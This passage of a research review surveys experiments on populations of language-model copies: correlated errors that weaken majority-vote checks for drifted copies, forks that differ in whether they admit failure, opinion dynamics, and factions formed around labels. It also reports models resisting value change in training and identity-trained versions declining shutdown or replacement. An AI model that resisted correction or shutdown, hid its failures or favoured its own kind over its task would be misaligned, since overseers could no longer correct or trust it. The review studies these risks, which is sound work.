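| 0.58 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.906 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Measured correlations tend to fall near the bottom of the table. Ferreira found values from 0.58 to 0.94 for two small models on arithmetic, logic and counting. On the same arithmetic problems, the larger model had a correlation of 0.92 and the smaller one 0.58, because the larger model gave more uniform answers. Raising the temperature made the copies more independent. On another set of arithmetic problems, the smaller model's correlation fell from about 0.82 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.37 at 1.3.

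*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Thirty copies were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so mixing models helps only somewhat. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)).

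Much of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for every copy. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of one model as observers of a player in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and found that all three observers were wrong together far more often than if their errors had been independent. Differences in how hard each player was to read explained most of the excess. The rough-estimate experiment also fits this account. After the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, two copies' remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Fresh copies thus shared a common bias, with independent noise on top, and showed no sign of falling into lasting types.

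These figures matter for the proposal to catch drifted copies by majority vote. If each of the thousand copies has an independent one-in-ten chance of having drifted, the vote is almost certain to work. If the correlation between copies is 0.2 and the vote works roughly like a vote of five independent copies, the majority is wrong a little under 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.9, the vote is hardly better than asking one copy, which is wrong 10% of the time.

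A high correlation also favours joint drift over a split, since copies that err together tend to move together. But the researchers measured it by giving every copy the same question, and copies in different offices rarely face the same one. The researchers did not measure the correlation between copies that had worked apart for months. It could fall as their files diverged, or rise if they read one another's messages and began to conform.

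A single average can also hide factions. Imagine 500 marsh copies and 500 lease copies, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each group and zero between the groups. The average over all pairs is about 0.4, the same as in a population without groups where every pair has a correlation of 0.4. To tell the two populations apart, the operator has to calculate the correlations within each office and between offices separately.

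### Forks from the same training

Forks can differ even if developers train them in the same way. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining four given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded only correct solutions, but also tracked failure disclosure, which is how often a model that fails admits it rather than saying nothing or presenting the wrong answer as right.

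Across 20 repetitions of the same training procedure, which differed in puzzle order and random sampling, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.340 and 0.490, while failure disclosure ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. Feng and colleagues then kept the puzzle order and sampling fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples for processing. This affects only rounding, much as server load does when a model answers questions. Across six such divisions, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463, while failure disclosure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. Repeating a run with the same division reproduced it exactly.

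Models can also diverge late in training. The researchers saved one model halfway through and continued its training ten times, changing only the random sampling. The ten results ranged from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the widest spread in eight such tests. The typical spread was much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

Behaviour that the training left open varied most. In a control experiment, the model had learned to say "Thanks for the question" sometimes, with no rule about when. After further training, how often it used the phrase ranged from never to 90% of the time across runs. When the researchers tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after further training. For the valley, this suggests that forks trained to draw up good embankment plans would become similarly good at that task, but could differ widely in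 anything the scores didn't measure, such as whether they tell the authority that a plan has failed.

When operators run many copies of one fork, the whole group shares that fork's peculiarities. Suppose the authority trains two forks by the same procedure and starts 500 copies of each. If one fork admits 85% of its failures and the other 19%, the population contains two distinct groups from the start, although nobody intended the difference. They would not yet be factions, because a difference in how often they admit failure gives them no reason to favour their own kind. But if both groups plan equally well, an operator who tested only the quality of their plans would not know that the groups existed.

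Developers can narrow the gap between runs. Feng and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged a model from moving far from its starting behaviour on the puzzles it failed. This cut the standard deviation of failure disclosure across runs from 0.189 to 0.089, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In a larger model, with 7 billion weights, the penalty cut the standard deviation from 0.281 to 0.090, and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

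The instability is not universal, since smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi model families did not produce the same large spread. The failure-disclosure experiment also can't show that forks come to want different things, because failure disclosure is not a final goal. If forks did come to want different things, they might be hard to realign. Arike and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, models sometimes acted to keep training from changing their values even when no prompt told them to.

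## Experiments on populations that talk to each other

When copies exchange messages, each copy's views depend on what the others write as well as on its own history. This could make the copies' views more alike, divide the copies into groups whose views grow further apart, or shift the whole population to a new view. Researchers have tested these possibilities with groups of agents running on one model, usually by tracking the agents' opinions or choices as they talk.

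### How far one agent moves another

In the bounded-confidence simulations, the programmer chose the coupling between agents, but *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measured it in language models. An agent gives its opinion as a number from 0 to 100, sees a neighbour's number and answers again. Yang varied the neighbour's number and fitted a line to the agent's new answers. The slope of the line is the coupling. A slope of 0 means the agent ignores its neighbour, and a slope of 1 means it adopts the neighbour's view completely.

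Across five models, coupling ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rise from 20 to 80 in the neighbour's number therefore raises the Claude agent's answer by about 9 points and the DeepSeek agent's by about 26. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Presenting the number as an impersonal figure instead of a neighbour's opinion also changed little, so the agents seem to treat an opinion as evidence rather than social pressure.

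A gap between two groups grows by itself only if their members move away from each other's views. Let *γ* be the coupling and *s* the share of an agent's neighbours who belong to the other group. Let *β* be the agent's response to those outsiders: −1 if they attract it as strongly as its own group does, 0 if it ignores them, and 1 if they repel it equally strongly. In a simplified model that Yang uses, each round multiplies the gap by

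1 + 2*γβs*.

With a coupling of 0.3 and a third of each agent's neighbours outside its group, a 10-point gap between groups shrinks to about 1 point after ten rounds if agents move towards outsiders. The gap grows to about 62 points if they move away from outsiders, and stays at 10 if they ignore them.

Yang tested for repulsion by giving an agent a strong opinion and a hostile neighbour. In all five models, the agent either moved towards the neighbour's opinion or kept its own.

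Yang then built populations with two communities, one starting with low opinions and the other with high ones. Among agents without special instructions, the gap between the communities shrank to 38–55% of its original size, depending on the model. Yang instructed other agents to show confirmation bias, which means favouring whatever supports the view they already have. Among these agents the gap barely changed, ending at 102–109% of its original size. In the valley, a line in one office's notes such as "treat the lease copies' figures with suspicion" might have the same effect.

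Agents that don't repel each other may still fail to agree. When groups of six debated in full sentences for four rounds, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly reached agreement, with final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. The DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups kept most of their initial disagreement and finished with spreads of 59 to 76 points. DeepSeek's result was surprising because its agents had been the most easily moved by a single number.

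A better predictor was how far an agent moved when a whole group argued against it in writing. This measure was 0.22 for Claude and 0.01 or less for DeepSeek. Across sixteen models, it correlated at −0.70 with the final spread of opinion. A developer who tested copies in pairs could therefore badly misjudge how they would behave in a group discussion.

### Whether the consensus comes from the group

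A group may reach agreement by averaging its members' views, or because every member goes back to what the model would say anyway. Yang tells these apart by starting the same discussion from different average opinions. Let *m*₀ be the group's average at the start and *p* the model's prior, which is the answer it gives on its own. The final average is then

*m* = (1 − *κ*)*m*₀ + *κp*,

where *κ* is the weight of the prior. Suppose a model on its own rates the importance of the valley's farmland at 40, and three groups of copies start with averages of 30, 50 and 70. If *κ* is 0, they finish where they started. If *κ* is 1, all three finish at 40, whatever their members thought at the beginning.

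Groups on all four models that Yang tested this way finished within about 1.5 points of their starting average on debatable questions, such as remote work and nuclear power. Some groups moved much further on some settled facts. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups fell by about 46 points, almost to the models' own rating of the claim. The Gemini groups averaged their members' views on this claim too.

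In a population of copies, a strong prior would pull drifted copies back to the model's default reading, much as rereading a fixed text would. But an ambiguous order is more like a debatable question than a settled fact, so the prior may do little to prevent drift. Yang also found that agents in the groups that converged gave almost no weight to their original opinions and adjusted from their latest ones. These agents resemble the copies in the drift model that corrected themselves only towards the group's average. Those copies agreed closely with each other, but their average wandered.

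### Neutral starts and selective attention

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) gave agents longer to talk. Ten agents running on the same model debated government subsidies for electric cars, usually for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a statement and then answered six survey questions. The researchers converted each agent's answers into a stance from −1 (against subsidies) to 1 (in favour) and measured the spread of opinion as the standard deviation of the ten stances.

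In the test closest to a population of fresh copies, all ten agents started with a stance of zero and had personas that favoured neither side. No population split in 30 rounds, and the final spread in stance was only about 0.03. The spread was just as small with selective attention, where each agent named the peers it took seriously and then heard only from them. But agents that all start with the same stance may have little to disagree about, and these agents had no separate files or tasks that could have led them to different stances.

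Selective attention mattered when the agents started with mixed views and a spread of 0.47. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose to hear peers who already agreed with them, and their final spread was 0.44, compared with 0.34 when everyone heard everyone. Agents on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such preference and converged under both conditions. Under a stricter rule, each agent kept only the single most convincing peer. GPT-4.1 agents remained widely spread, but no population polarised. Selective listening thus preserved existing disagreements without creating new ones, much as a low tolerance does in the bounded-confidence models.

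Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also ran the mixed groups without discussion, with each agent simply answering the survey repeatedly. The spread of opinion among the GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.47 to 0.60. Among the Claude Opus 5 agents it fell to 0.14, close to the 0.16 they reached with discussion, so the exchange of views apparently did not cause their agreement. For Claude Sonnet 5, discussion left opinions further apart than repeated surveys alone did. An observer who saw only a group's discussion could easily credit it with a consensus that the model would have produced anyway.

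### When the agents start on opposite sides

The researchers then assigned sides. Five agents received personas firmly in favour of subsidies, such as a climate scientist who considers them a moral necessity, and five received personas firmly against, such as the head of a taxpayers' union. Without discussion, every agent on all five models in this test stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds. Discussion broke down the division for some models only:

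| Model | Final spread without discussion | Final spread with discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

The GPT-4.1 agents stayed in two clear camps, and those in favour of subsidies became more extreme, moving from an average of 0.67 to 0.91. Half of the Claude Opus 5 agents moved by more than 0.5, a quarter of the scale. If an authority told some copies to speak for the farms and others for the wildlife, whether the division lasted might therefore depend on the model.

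The ranking of models by how much disagreement remained was similar when the agents with mixed views debated a four-day working week instead. The main patterns also held with 20 agents and 40 rounds. However, the researchers repeated each condition only three to five times.

For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the formula that best fit discussions among agents with mixed views gave lasting weight to each agent's starting stance. This differs from Yang's result for the Claude and GPT groups, possibly because these agents had fixed personas that kept reminding them where they had started. A written order that stays in every copy's context might anchor a population in the same way.

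### Agreement on conventions

Copies also need to agree on matters that have no right answer. In the valley, they might need a common definition of "lower fields" before they can exchange plans. Researchers study this kind of agreement with the naming game, in which two agents each choose a word and score points if they match. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 agents. Each agent had ten letters to choose from and a memory of its last five meetings. The prompt didn't mention a population and rewarded agents only for matching their current partner. Populations on all four models still came to use a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached consensus.

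Some letters won much more often than others, even on models whose fresh agents chose evenly among them. Using a version with only two letters, M and Q, the researchers traced this to how agents respond to their memories. In one history, an agent chose M while its partner chose Q, and then chose Q while its next partner chose M. On its next turn, it chose M about 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters throughout this history, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time.

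This kind of preference appears only after a copy has interacted with others, so testing fresh copies can't reveal it. It can still steer a whole population towards one outcome. If copies settle the meaning of an ambiguous order through similar interactions, they could all drift towards a reading that no single copy favoured at the start.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) extended the game to as many as 100,000 simulated agents. They used records of how four models respond to every possible memory instead of querying a model at each meeting. The agents chose between two words, such as "tall" and "short". They reached consensus in every run for 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair.

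Both exceptions involved Llama 3.1. When any agent could meet any other, its agents never agreed on "young" or "old", or on "more" or "less". They had no regular partners with whom to form a camp, so they stayed scattered rather than dividing into groups. When the researchers gave each agent four fixed partners, the population always agreed on either "young" or "old". The pattern of contacts sometimes also determined which word the agents chose. In the largest populations, GPT-4o agents always agreed on "she" when anyone could meet anyone, and always on "he" when each had four fixed partners.

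Rival conventions can also persist when agents have fixed partners. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the game with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each of which could meet only three others. Some networks consisted of tight clusters with few links between them, while others connected the agents more evenly. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten meetings, and each run lasted 1,600 meetings, or about 200 per agent.

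More conventions survived in the clustered networks and when agents had longer memories. With a memory of ten meetings, the clustered populations settled after about 190 meetings, compared with 615 for the others, but on several letters instead of one. Pairs still matched about 89% of the time, because most agents met only partners from their own cluster. Agents that linked two clusters did worse because they received conflicting signals from the two sides.

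These clusters are the clearest case of lasting groups that formed without anyone assigning sides. The agents had identical weights and instructions, and differed only in whom they met and what they remembered. The clusters are still not factions, because the letters meant nothing and no agent gave its own cluster special help. In the valley, the equivalent would be two offices that use "lower fields" for different pieces of land, which could cause miscoordination without hostility.

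### A thousand rounds of conversation

Much longer conversations tend to stay in a narrow range of subjects. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents running on one model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic or a goal. Software stored the agents' past exchanges and put relevant ones back into their contexts. The researchers converted each ten-round stretch into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared stretches by cosine distance, which is 0 for the same meaning and close to 1 for unrelated meanings.

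Across 15 runs on five models, the second half of the conversation stayed close in meaning to the first ten rounds, at an average distance of only 0.19, although the agents kept using new words. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse. Human discussions on Reddit, similar in topic and length, covered a wider range. Separate runs of the same model also stayed fairly close to each other, so teams of copies with no contact may discuss similar things.

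The researchers tried thirteen ways to broaden the range of the conversation, including mixing different models, adding more agents and removing the long-term memory, but none worked reliably. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 agents a vocabulary about 36 times as large, while the distance they moved from their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Random sampling can therefore make copies' messages look varied without making their ideas more varied. A single agent that talked only to itself levelled off similarly, so the narrowing may not depend on agents influencing each other.

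Agents on all four models in this part of the analysis also asked more questions and made fewer statements over time. On other measures, the direction of change depended on the model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 agents moved towards collectivist themes, while Phi-4 agents moved towards individualist ones. If copies with an objective behaved similarly, their shared weights would make them more likely to drift together than to split.

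However, copies can keep to a narrow range of subjects without agreeing about them. If two camps argued about herons and wheat for 1,000 rounds, this method would still record their conversation as collapsed.

### Whether the agents are just agreeable

Training models to be helpful can also make them sycophantic, or too ready to tell others what they want to hear. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents on two small models debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. The agents came to agree with the statement under discussion, whether it was that the ship stays the same or that it becomes different. Copies with this tendency would be united, but the authority could have little confidence in what they united around, since it might depend on how somebody first phrased the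 question.

The evidence is mixed on whether agreeableness explains the other results. Yang's agents responded to impersonal numbers about as strongly as to a neighbour's opinion, which suggests that they weren't just being polite. Kong and colleagues reduced a small Llama model's bias towards compliance by 58% by altering its internal workings, and its conversations still narrowed. But the Claude Opus 5 agents kept their assigned sides when alone and often gave them up when with other agents, as agreeable agents would. If agreeable training holds populations together, copies trained to be less agreeable might behave more like the GPT-4.1 agents, which stayed in their camps.

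Models may also recognise an experiment and produce the result they have read about. Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection to the naming game, noting that a model identified it as a coordination game and predicted quick convergence. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models assumed they had a single opponent and recommended repeating the first successful choice. If all the agents had done this, different pairs would have stuck with different letters, and the population would never have agreed. The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were following a remembered script, but it doesn't rule out more general effects of what they had read.

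### An audit of collective effects

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) checked 576 studies of language model societies, from 350 papers, against six standards, including whether the agents really interact, whether the prompt dictates the result, and whether a model can guess what the experiment is testing. About 91% of the studies failed at least one standard. When shown the studies' instructions, six recent models correctly identified the purpose 65% of the time. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, cites this audit as evidence that most reported collective effects in such societies vanish or reverse under proper controls, which is a broader claim than the audit supports.

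The auditors reran only five experiments, which they chose partly because the code was available. Four of the reported effects weakened substantially or disappeared. In a simulation of fake news, for example, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. The fifth effect, in which a few agents collect many of the connections in a growing social network, persisted. Failing a standard is therefore a reason to doubt a result but doesn't show that it is false, and five experiments can't establish how many of the 576 studies are wrong.

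The audit is also about using AI agents to learn about people. One of its standards requires agents with diverse backgrounds, because identical copies may agree too easily to represent a human society. That standard doesn't suit a developer who wants to know how identical copies behave, since the experiment should reproduce their similarity. The standards on steering and recognition still apply. For example, Yang's frozen communities were following an instruction, so Yang describes their division as induced.

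Populations have not stayed together in every experiment. Chen mentions that Piao and colleagues reported spontaneous polarisation, but lists their report among experiments in which the agents had group labels. Labels may cause divisions that wouldn't otherwise arise.

### Opinions, objectives and time

An agent in these experiments can change its mind about car subsidies without giving up any of its goals. Copies that protect different final goals could be much harder to reconcile than these agents. The experiments more closely match copies that disagree only about what the objective they were all given requires.

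None of these experiments gives copies of one model a common long-term objective and persistent memory:

| Experiment | What the agents remembered | What they were trying to do | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, written debates | The discussion so far | Give an opinion | 4 rounds |
| Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues | Their own recent opinions | Discuss a policy in character | 20 to 40 rounds |
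| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Their last 5 meetings | Match a partner's choice | About 15 rounds to agree |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Their last 2 to 10 meetings | Maximise their own scores | About 200 meetings per agent |
| Kong and colleagues | Past exchanges, in long-term storage | Nothing in particular | 200 to 1,000 rounds |

None of these experiments gave agents both a clear objective and a long memory, and the one with the longest memory had no objective. In most of them, the agents also learned about the world only from each other, whereas the marsh and lease copies would receive new and different files every day. This steady supply of different evidence is the most likely source of a lasting division, and most of the experiments leave it out.

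A small pilot offers tentative evidence about the effect of persistent memory. Three agents running on a Claude model, acting as proposer, critic and synthesiser, discussed a rotating list of 20 claims for about 50 rounds. In the run with memory, the agents' word choices tended to diverge over time. The rank correlation between time and difference was 0.51, where 1 would mean an uninterrupted rise. In the run without memory it was 0.12, which is compatible with no trend.

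However, the average difference between the agents was almost identical in the two runs, and there was only one run of each kind. The agents always spoke in the same order, and the measurements came from overlapping stretches of the discussion, which makes a trend look more certain than it is. The pilot didn't test whether the three agents had developed different goals, so the difference in wording may mean only that the critic came to sound more like a critic.

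## Experiments with group labels, assigned identities and committed minorities

Copies of one model that only talk to each other rarely split into camps, so some researchers have added something that might divide them, such as visible group labels, a few members that never change their position, or a mix of personalities. These experiments show what is enough to produce a faction. They don't measure how often factions arise when nobody adds a cause deliberately, which depends partly on whether ordinary deployments add one by accident.

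### Factions that follow a label

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a common goal and no individual rewards. The agents came from several model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. The researchers counted a group as factional only if its interaction network divided into communities that matched the agents' labels and the agents also favoured peers with the same label.

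In each round, every agent made a choice and sent it to two peers with a short message. The researchers recorded how often a recipient made the same choice in the next round, then compared this rate between pairs of agents with the same label and pairs with different labels. Pairs that never made contact counted as zero, so this measure also rose when agents wrote mostly to others with the same label. An algorithm also sorted the agents into communities, and the researchers scored how well these matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

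In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted to remove members one at a time until only a few remained. The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families. Some groups saw no labels, some saw each agent's true family, and some saw shuffled labels, so that every agent had the wrong family name.

All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family labels produced factions, and none of the 12 without labels did. Match scores were 0.02–0.08 without labels. With true labels, they were 0.24–0.53 in the election game and 0.55–0.76 in the removal game. When the labels were shuffled, the communities matched them much more closely than they matched the agents' real families. Arbitrary colour labels such as teal and coral also divided the agents, with the match score reaching 0.95 in one removal experiment.

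One Qwen model that had been told it was a GPT model switched its vote to another agent labelled as GPT, explaining that backing a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence". The models were unlikely to notice that a label was false. They named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers when they had no label, and repeated a false label in 78% of answers when given one.

Labels also made the groups worse at their tasks. Across the two games, groups with true labels used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Groups also answered difficult science questions by electing a leader whose answer counted for everyone. Groups of 12 answered 72% correctly without labels and 64% with true ones. In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but backed another Qwen agent, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. It then adopted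 that agent's wrong answer, which the group submitted.

Del Giudice and colleagues describe the two games as having no stakes, but the instructions gave the agents something to compete over. The elected leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would pass on their orders. The removal game allowed as many survivors as there were members of the smallest family, so one whole family could survive. Groups without labels had the same instructions and didn't split, so the labels still made the difference. But the agents had no track records to judge each other by, so a shared label may have been a convenient way to choose a candidate rather than a sign of loyalty.

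The agents also weren't copies of one model. But false labels and colours divided them about as much as true ones did, which suggests that the division didn't depend on differences in their weights. Copies with visible labels could therefore divide too.

### Favouritism learned from the group

Psychologists have long known that meaningless labels can divide people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes the classic test, in which researchers randomly assign people to groups and ask them to share out resources, and people often favour their own group.

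Chen adapted this test for societies of eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with or without the log and the labels. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other.

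In earlier experiments of this kind, agents could not keep any points, so they gave up nothing by favouring their own group. In that setup, the label alone increased favouritism by 6.2 points on GPT-4.1 mini, and ten rounds of history added only 0.4. When agents could keep points, the label's effect fell to 1.8 and history added 3.8. History added about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the favouritism extended to newcomers who had a group label but no record.

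To find out what the agents were learning from the log, Chen replaced it with invented histories:

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone divides evenly | The agent's own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

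The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do, even when this meant favouring the other group. Fixed loyalty to their own group should not produce negative values in the last column. An individual's record could also outweigh group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group.

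GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost always divided the points evenly in live play. Astra did so in 590 of 592 decisions. For Astra and Sonnet, this fairness depended on how the society began. The agents started by sharing equally, saw everyone else do the same, and continued. When the log showed a divided society, Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group, and Opus was the only model that largely did not.

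This seems to conflict with the finding that labels alone divided agents in the election game, but the two studies are compatible if labels create a small initial preference and imitation strengthens it. In the election game, an agent had to vote for somebody, so it lost nothing directly by choosing a candidate with its own label. The agents also played for up to 20 rounds, so they had time to see others voting by label and copy them.

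The difference between a norm and an identity matters to an operator because the operator can change a norm by changing the record. If the lease copies' shared log shows them putting off requests from the marsh office, a new copy that reads it may do the same. If the log shows even-handed cooperation, the new copy might cooperate too.

Chen also tested how agents react when their own group turns against them, using an invented continuation in which two members targeted the agent and the rest went along. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 92% of agents then gave up three of their ten points to change groups. When agents could not leave, a public reprimand of the two members by the rest of the group restored the agent's stated attachment more than an apology or returned points did on most models. People in the Facebook experiment similarly had less desire to leave when fellow members objected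 to a post.

The size of these effects depended on how the prompt was worded. A plain-prose version removed the effect of history in some smaller models, so the strongest evidence comes from the nine models that showed it under every wording. The experiments show how favouritism can spread through a population of copies, but not how copies would begin to disagree about their objective, because the agents had no shared objective to interpret.

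### Members that never change their minds

A few copies that never change their choice could divide a population or convert it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the word-matching naming game. Once a population running on one model had settled on a word, the researchers added committed agents that always used a different word.

The share of committed agents needed to replace a word depended heavily on which two words were competing. In one DeepSeek population, 3% was enough to replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. When a committed minority succeeded, the whole population usually switched to its word rather than dividing into stable camps. For some pairs of words on a Llama model, neither word stayed dominant, and the agents remained unsettled without forming stable camps.

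If interpretations of an objective behave like these words, 30 copies that never change their reading might move a thousand others towards one reading of "valley" but fail to move them towards another. An operator could also protect the original reading by keeping a committed minority of copies permanently fixed on it. But the agents had no reason to prefer one word except that others used it, whereas a copy with a file on nesting grounds has a reason to resist changing its reading.

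*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) tested opinions instead of words. Fifty agents on a Llama 3.2 model debated policy for ten rounds, with opinions measured on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Up to ten of the agents kept a fixed opinion of 2. On AI safety regulation, the other agents moved by an average of 0.02 with no fixed agents, 0.25 with two and 1.49 with ten.

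On the other three topics, the agents moved 0.66 to 0.78 towards agreement even with no fixed agents. They drifted together, apparently because the model itself leans that way. On climate change, the shift was smaller with two fixed agents (0.61) than with none (0.77). Researchers could therefore credit a stubborn minority with movement that would have happened anyway. Because every fixed agent pushed towards agreement, the experiment can't show whether a minority could move the population against the model's own leaning.

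The agents' explanations also came to resemble those of the fixed agents, sometimes even when their opinions had moved only moderately. An operator who read only their messages could therefore overestimate how much they agreed.

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built larger populations of 104 agents with different personas. In a simulated congressional election, they told five agents to hold extreme views and never change them. With three of the four models, the population's average view moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists on a seven-point scale. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it moved only 0.9 points, and the extremists remained a small, separate group.

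In a simulated financial crisis, the agents' opinions shifted by about 2.8 points with one extremist in the group, and by almost the same amount with ten. The extremists may not have caused this shift, because the researchers measured it against a survey taken before any discussion and never ran the discussion without an extremist. Talking about a crisis may have been enough to alarm the agents, which would also explain why ten extremists had no more effect than one.

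Their last experiment had a better control, comparing populations with and without agents set on exploiting others. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other for points. With GPT-5.5, the cooperation rate was 95.4% without the exploitative agents and 83.0% with them. Five agents that never cooperated would by themselves have lowered the rate only to about 91%, so the others must have become less cooperative too. This is a loss of trust across the population rather than a division into two sides.

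### Mixed personalities

Operators might also give copies different personalities, for example to get a wider range of ideas. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, ran 991 simulations of social networks, mostly with 100 agents each, and varied the agents' personalities through their prompts. All the agents in a simulation ran on the same model. They debated topics such as gun control for 30 rounds and could choose whom to follow.

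Making the personalities more varied spread opinions out but made the agents less likely to separate into like-minded groups. In societies with nearly uniform personalities, the variance of opinion fell from about 1.26 to 0.49, and the share of replies between agents on opposite sides fell from 16.5% to about 4%. Bin Tareaf describes these societies as consensual echo chambers. They are the closest parallel to copies with one default character, and suggest that such copies are more likely to drift together than to split.

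Agents with similar personalities didn't always agree. When all the agents tended to be highly neurotic, meaning prone to anxiety and negative emotion, they became more extreme and more divided. One such society of 100 agents ended up split 51 to 49 on gun control, while a highly agreeable society ended up split 98 to 2. Giving every copy the same character can therefore make a split more likely.

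The echo chambers don't seem to come only from the platform showing agents posts from others with similar opinions, because 33 of 36 effects kept the same direction when Bin Tareaf removed this feature. The choice of model mattered more. On Qwen2.5-7B, uniform personalities hardly changed the spread of opinion, and varied ones reduced it. These agents also had no common objective, so two camps on gun control are evidence of divided opinion rather than of a faction working against the other agents.

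### What a model counts as itself

A copy might cooperate with other copies because it regards them as itself. Hao and Ho told five ordinary open-weight models about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes.

The researchers then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was its objective, and so on. The dialogues contained no preferences or instructions about how to behave. They then asked each version whether it would approve being shut down and replaced, either by an identical deployment or by an unrelated one that could do the job equally well. The table shows the averages across the five models.

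| What "I" refers to | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model lineage | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Objective | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| This running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The untrained models accepted an unrelated replacement slightly more often than an identical one, so they showed no preference for copies. Most of the trained models treated an identical deployment as a continuation of themselves. The figure for lineage is low partly because many answers described both deployments as parts of one larger self, and the researchers counted these answers as "no".

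Copies would draw the boundary of their population differently under each of these identities. Copies that identify with their weights would see a fork trained on marsh work as somebody else, while those that identify with their model lineage would still include it. Identifying with the objective could unite copies and forks, but only while they agree on what the objective is. A marsh copy might think a farm-minded copy has abandoned the objective and is therefore no longer the same individual. When a church splits, the two sides can have a similar dispute over which of them is still the original church.

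That last step is a prediction, because Hao and Ho never put two copies together to see whether they would form factions. Their experiment shows that a few descriptive statements can change how a model treats its copies when it chooses between options in a written scenario, but they trained each version only once. A model that accepts being replaced by a copy may still be willing to overrule that copy in a dispute.

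### Labels in real deployments

Developers are unlikely to train copies on one of these identities by accident, but they could much more easily give copies group labels without meaning to. Del Giudice and colleagues point out that instructions, names and message headers can reveal an agent's identity or role to other agents. An authority that names its copies "Lease Office 212" and "Marsh Office 87" just to keep its records in order has also labelled every message they send.

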